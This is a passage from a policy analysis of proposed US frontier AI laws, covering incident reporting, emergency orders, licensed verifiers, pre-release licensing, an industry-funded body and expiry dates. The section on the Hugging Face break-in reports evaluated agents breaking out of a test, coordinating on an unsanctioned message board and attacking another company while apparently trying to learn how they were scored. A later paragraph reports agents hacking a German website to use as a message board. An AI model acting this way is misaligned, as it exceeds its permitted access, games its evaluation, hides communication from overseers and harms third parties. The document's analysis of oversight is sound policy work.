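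Larger developers would have more duties. All frontier developers would have to report serious incidents and publish information about each new model. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an auditor to check that they do. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a private firm licensed by the government to judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough.

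A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules and license the verifiers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes this rule-making authority as narrow. But the bill sets only the minimum that rules on safety frameworks must cover, so an ambitious official could keep adding to them. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary, so senators would not hold a confirmation hearing, where they often extract promises from nominees.

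Congress would learn more about the government's emergency orders than about the incidents behind them. Four committees would get a copy of each order within three days, and a report twice a year on how the government had used its emergency power. Congress would get one anonymised summary of incidents a year, starting by January 2028. Its auditors would also report each year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry. The bill has no expiry date.

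### The Hugging Face break-in

An incident just before the bill's introduction shows how differently its definitions work. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were apparently trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

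If the July text had been in force, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the break-in, even assuming that nobody was seriously hurt and that the damage was far below $1 billion. The bill counts "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident whether or not anyone suffers harm. It does not define the phrase, so OpenAI could have argued that it had not lost control because its staff could still switch the agents off. That argument would have been weak, because hundreds of agents were attacking another company from a test that was supposed to contain them.

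The bill lists deception separately, with much the same limits as California's law, including the exception for tests designed to provoke it. Loss of control has no such exception, so OpenAI could not have avoided reporting on the grounds that the agents were in an evaluation.

| Power or duty in the July text | What triggers it | Would the break-in have done so? |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the government within 72 hours | Loss of control | Almost certainly |
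| Report to the police within 24 hours | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Probably not |
| Extra assessment on the under secretary's orders | A significant change in risk, for example after an incident | Yes, if the under secretary wanted one |
| Fine for the break-in itself | Breach of the developer's own safety framework | Only if OpenAI had broken its framework |
| Order to suspend or restrict the model | Imminent catastrophic risk | Possibly |

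The bill would have allowed an emergency order before any disaster, because it defines catastrophic risk by what a model might do. The agents' conduct was already on the bill's list, since they had carried out a cyberattack and probably evaded OpenAI's control. Officials would still have needed to show a material risk that the same model would contribute to harm on the required scale. They could have argued that many companies download software and models from Hugging Face, so agents that altered those files might do more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI could have replied that the agents were only looking for information about their test and that it had since repaired the barriers around them.

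The word "imminent" would not have helped OpenAI much. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a risk can be present even if the disaster is years away. A judge might read the phrase more strictly, but except on constitutional grounds, no court could review a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one.

The timetable would have been tight for both OpenAI and the secretary. A provisional order would have lasted at most 45 days. If OpenAI had asked for a hearing on the tenth day, the last day allowed, and the secretary had taken the full 30 days to decide, five days would have remained to issue a final order. At the hearing, the secretary would have had to show adequate evidence. A final order would have lasted 90 days, and the secretary would have needed a new finding to renew it.

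The duty to report might have mattered more than the power to suspend. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) describes an earlier incident in May, when OpenAI's agents hacked a German website and used it as a message board. According to a Reuters report that Irwin quotes, OpenAI officials had known for weeks when the news came out on 4 September. If they had known for 21 days, they would have been 18 days late in reporting the incident under the July text, and the maximum fine would have been $18 million. That is less than 0.2% of the $10 billion that a company must spend on AI to reach the bill's top tier, so OpenAI might have worried more about the embarrassment of a public lawsuit.

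Even if OpenAI had reported the break-in promptly, most members of Congress would have had to wait for the annual summary, which would not have named the company. The under secretary would have known within three days, as would any state attorneys general who had signed up for such reports. State attorneys general could have sued if OpenAI had failed to report, which gives the bill a fire alarm outside the federal government.

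The break-in also shows how quickly legislators try to add to a list after a scare. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on a separate bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. A month later, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, was seeking to add wording on containment to it (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The act's July text already covered loss of control but dealt mostly with what a developer should do afterwards.

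Of the other bills, the MONITOR Act would require approval before release. That would not by itself have prevented the break-in, because it happened during a test inside OpenAI. The SAFE AI draft would have evaluators work inside companies, and they might have noticed the agents' message board. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which could have given Hugging Face a claim for its losses even if officials did nothing.

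### Verifiers that developers hire

Private verification appeals to people who doubt that a government can keep up with AI. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he said that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He wants a competitive market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". Such firms could pay staff more than the civil service does and change their tests without waiting for a new regulation.

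Like the auditors in the White House accord, however, the verifiers would depend on the developer for their next contract. Suppose a verifier expects to make $10 million a year from one developer for five years, and a critical report would create a 40% chance of losing that $50 million. The expected loss is $20 million. A lenient report would instead put at risk the verifier's licence, worth, say, $100 million. On these figures, leniency is more profitable unless the verifier thinks the chance of being caught and losing the licence is above 20%. A failure that could cause a rare disaster may stay hidden for years, so the threat of losing the licence will be weak unless someone regularly repeats the verifier's work.

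The July text would require verifiers to show that they were independent of the industry, report where their money came from and assess each client at least every six months. They would send their reports to the government and the developer at the same time, so a developer could not negotiate changes to a draft that the government never saw. The under secretary could order another assessment to check the findings. The under secretary would also have to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it had approved turned out to lack acceptable precautions, unless the verifier had found the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

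But the bill would also protect careless verifiers from lawsuits. After a catastrophe, victims could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence". This immunity would help new firms enter a market where one mistake could bankrupt them. It would also leave the government as almost the only body able to punish negligence, so the market would fall far short of making verifiers answer for outcomes.

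An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a better way to pay auditors. Factories there had chosen and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a system in which auditors audited randomly assigned factories, were paid from a central fund and faced random checks of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

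The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each change mattered. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also far easier than judging an AI model. Still, Congress could copy the system cheaply by having the under secretary assign verifiers and pay them from a fee on developers.

Random assignment works best with many verifiers and many clients, and frontier AI has few of either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a blueprint that also relied on private assessors, notes that there are only about five frontier developers and suggests that the government might be able to assess them faster and more independently than a new private industry could. Government assessors would have no clients to lose, though they might still worry about upsetting a president who wanted a model released.

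### Approval before release

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing a model, whereas the July FRONTIER text would let them release it unless the commerce secretary ordered them not to. Licensing is much safer if officials are slow or the danger is hard to see, because developers could not release a model while officials were still deciding. Congress could also observe approvals easily, because each licence is a decision with a date and a responsible official.

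Assessing models before approving them could cause long delays. If the regulator had three teams and each needed two months to assess a model, it could assess 18 models a year. If developers submitted 30 new or heavily modified models, 12 would still be waiting at the end of the year. To assess all 30, the regulator would need two more teams or would have to spend less time on each model. Similarly, the Institute for Security and Technology thinks a proposed release gate at CAISI would constrain developers only to the extent that the agency had the staff and tools to keep pace with new models. A backlog would give officials a strong reason to approve models after a superficial look, and outsiders could not easily tell a quick assessment from a careless one.

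Licensing also creates the kind of barrier to entry that Stigler thought established industries wanted most. A company with thousands of employees can assign fifty of them to an application, while a start-up may run out of money before it gets an answer. The danger is smaller if the law covers only the most expensive models, because a developer that can afford to train one can probably afford to apply for a license. The danger would grow if officials extended licensing to cheaper models, which established developers might encourage.

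Officials could also abuse approval for political reasons. If a developer had criticised the president, they could delay its model by requesting more tests, which would have the same effect as refusing approval. This danger also exists without licensing. In June the White House got Anthropic to disable Fable 5 with no licensing law in place, so a statute might make such decisions fairer by requiring officials to give reasons and letting companies challenge them in court. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as, in effect, formalising what the Trump administration already does.

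The July FRONTIER text protects more directly against arbitrary orders. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would have to give written reasons, publish final orders and lift an order once the danger had passed. But if the secretary refused to act against a dangerous model, no other department could restrict it because of that risk. And because the president can dismiss the secretary, a determined president could still press for an order or prevent one.

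Some of the companies that these bills would regulate are trying to influence the wording. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Researchers who study capture rarely get such good evidence of what a company wants. They could compare the draft line by line with any later law to see whether it adopted Anthropic's wording.

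The draft does not show that Anthropic has captured anyone. Companies may lawfully propose legislation, and Anthropic may believe its version would serve the public. In December, Hashim and colleagues called the SAFE AI draft and the MONITOR Act the strongest AI bills to date, so Congress's main proposals were not moving towards the weaker approach. Industry support for a rule does not prove capture either. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff welcomed the largest companies' calls for regulation and described independent monitors inside AI companies as one of the most promising suggestions. He wanted a law requiring monitors at every company, so that a developer could not withdraw its consent after a bad report.

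### An industry-funded body modelled on FINRA

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organization that writes rules for US brokerage firms, inspects them and can fine or expel them. The firms pay for it through fees, and the SEC supervises it.

A body like this could solve CAISI's staffing problem, because it could pay salaries closer to those of the developers and would not lose its budget when Congress missed a deadline. It could also revise its tests quickly. Its work would be about as measurable as a government regulator's if Congress made it publish its methods and results. Otherwise the public might learn less, because the Freedom of Information Act does not cover FINRA.

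Dependence on members' funding is a bigger danger in AI than in brokerage. FINRA oversees about 3,000 firms, so it can offend almost any one of them without endangering its budget. If five frontier developers shared the costs of an AI body equally, each would supply a fifth of its budget. A threat by one to leave would be a crisis unless the law made membership compulsory and fixed the fees. The members would also include Hassabis's own company, and all five might agree on standards that they already met but a new competitor could not. In that case, the rivalry that Macey relied on would not protect newcomers.

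Congress would control the private body only indirectly. It could question the agency in the SEC's role, perhaps the Commerce Department, which would then have to press the body. If a dangerous model passed the body's tests, the department and the body could blame each other. Congress could make responsibility clearer by letting the department reject the body's rules and repeat its tests, but the department would then need many of the specialists that the body was meant to provide.

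The history of brokerage regulation, as described by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests that the government's role would grow. In 1938 Congress authorised associations of brokers to police their own members under the SEC's supervision. In 1975 it required the SEC to approve most changes to the associations' rules in advance and let the SEC rewrite those rules itself. FINRA, the brokers' private regulator, was already under close federal control when it took its present form in 2007.

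Congress approved the main steps, so this was not mission creep in the strict sense. Still, the history shows that a developer who supported a private body to avoid federal regulation might get both. It should encourage supporters of strong oversight, because a modest industry body could give Congress something to build on. The courts may also push an AI body toward federal oversight. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision. A private body that tried to keep a model off the market would face a similar challenge.

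### Lists that can grow and laws that expire

The simplest compromise between a closed list and a vague mandate is to add a catch-all clause to a list like the FRONTIER Act's, covering "other conduct that creates a similar risk of mass casualties or damage". The regulator could then act on a hazard that nobody had foreseen. But developers would not know which hazards to prepare for, and a judge might read the clause as narrowly as the Supreme Court read the health officials' power during the pandemic.

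A temporary catch-all would limit that uncertainty. Congress could let the regulator add a hazard for 12 months, provided the regulator published its evidence and told the relevant committees. The addition would lapse unless Congress wrote it into law. Our AI tester could then restrict a deceptive model at once, and legislators would make the lasting decision. They could let an addition they disliked lapse instead of having to cancel it with a new law, which the president could veto. But an addition could also lapse because Congress was busy, even if nearly everyone supported it. A regulator might also try to renew the same addition every year, so the law would have to require new evidence for each renewal, much as the July FRONTIER text does for provisional orders.

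Scheduled reviews deal with slower changes. Under that text, the under secretary would review the rules on safety frameworks every year and the coverage thresholds every two years. The threshold review would be more useful if the under secretary could lower the thresholds as well as raise them. An agency that reviews its own mandate may be reluctant to admit that a hazard no longer matters, so Congress could give part of the job to its own auditors. Reviews also take staff time, and they give developers, who can afford to attend every one, a regular opportunity to argue for weaker rules.

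An expiry date puts more pressure on Congress than a review does, because the regulator loses its powers if legislators do nothing. Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a blueprint for AI regulation with a nine-year expiry. In that time, voters would elect the whole House at least four times, fill every Senate seat at least once, and vote in two or three presidential elections, so a renewed mandate would reflect more than a brief period of alarm. Expiry would also address Justice Gorsuch's worry about the difficulty of taking power back from an agency, because the powers would lapse without Congress having to pass a repeal that the president could veto.

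The same expiry rule also makes it easy to end a useful regulator. In July 2023 the federal programme to protect chemical plants from terrorists expired because the Senate did not pass an extension in time, although the House had just voted 409 to 1 for one. Frontier developers could exploit a deadline by asking for weaker rules in return for not opposing renewal. Specialists might start leaving a year or two before the date, when the regulator most needed to prove its worth. Congress could soften the deadline by letting only the power to block models lapse at first, while existing duties such as incident reporting continued for another year.

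A nine-year expiry date would also do little to correct a list of hazards that was out of date after two years, so it would need to accompany a quicker way of changing the list. The FRONTIER Act's limits of 45 and 90 days on emergency orders stop a single order from becoming permanent, but they do nothing about a regulator that drifts from its original task over several years.

Independent funding is one of Barkow's protections against capture, but it would weaken Congress's control over the regulator by removing the budget power that Congress used against the Federal Trade Commission. The July FRONTIER text would charge developers a fee that covers only the cost of registering them, so the regulator's other work would still depend on yearly budgets.

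Congress could combine the two by setting a compulsory fee in the statute, based on each developer's spending on AI, and letting it run for the same nine years as the regulator's powers. Developers could not bargain over the amount, and a hostile committee could not withhold the regulator's funding in an ordinary year. But legislators could then use funding to check the regulator only once every nine years, instead of every year. They would therefore need a quicker way to correct a regulator that went wrong early on, such as passing a new law to reduce the fee, which the president could veto.
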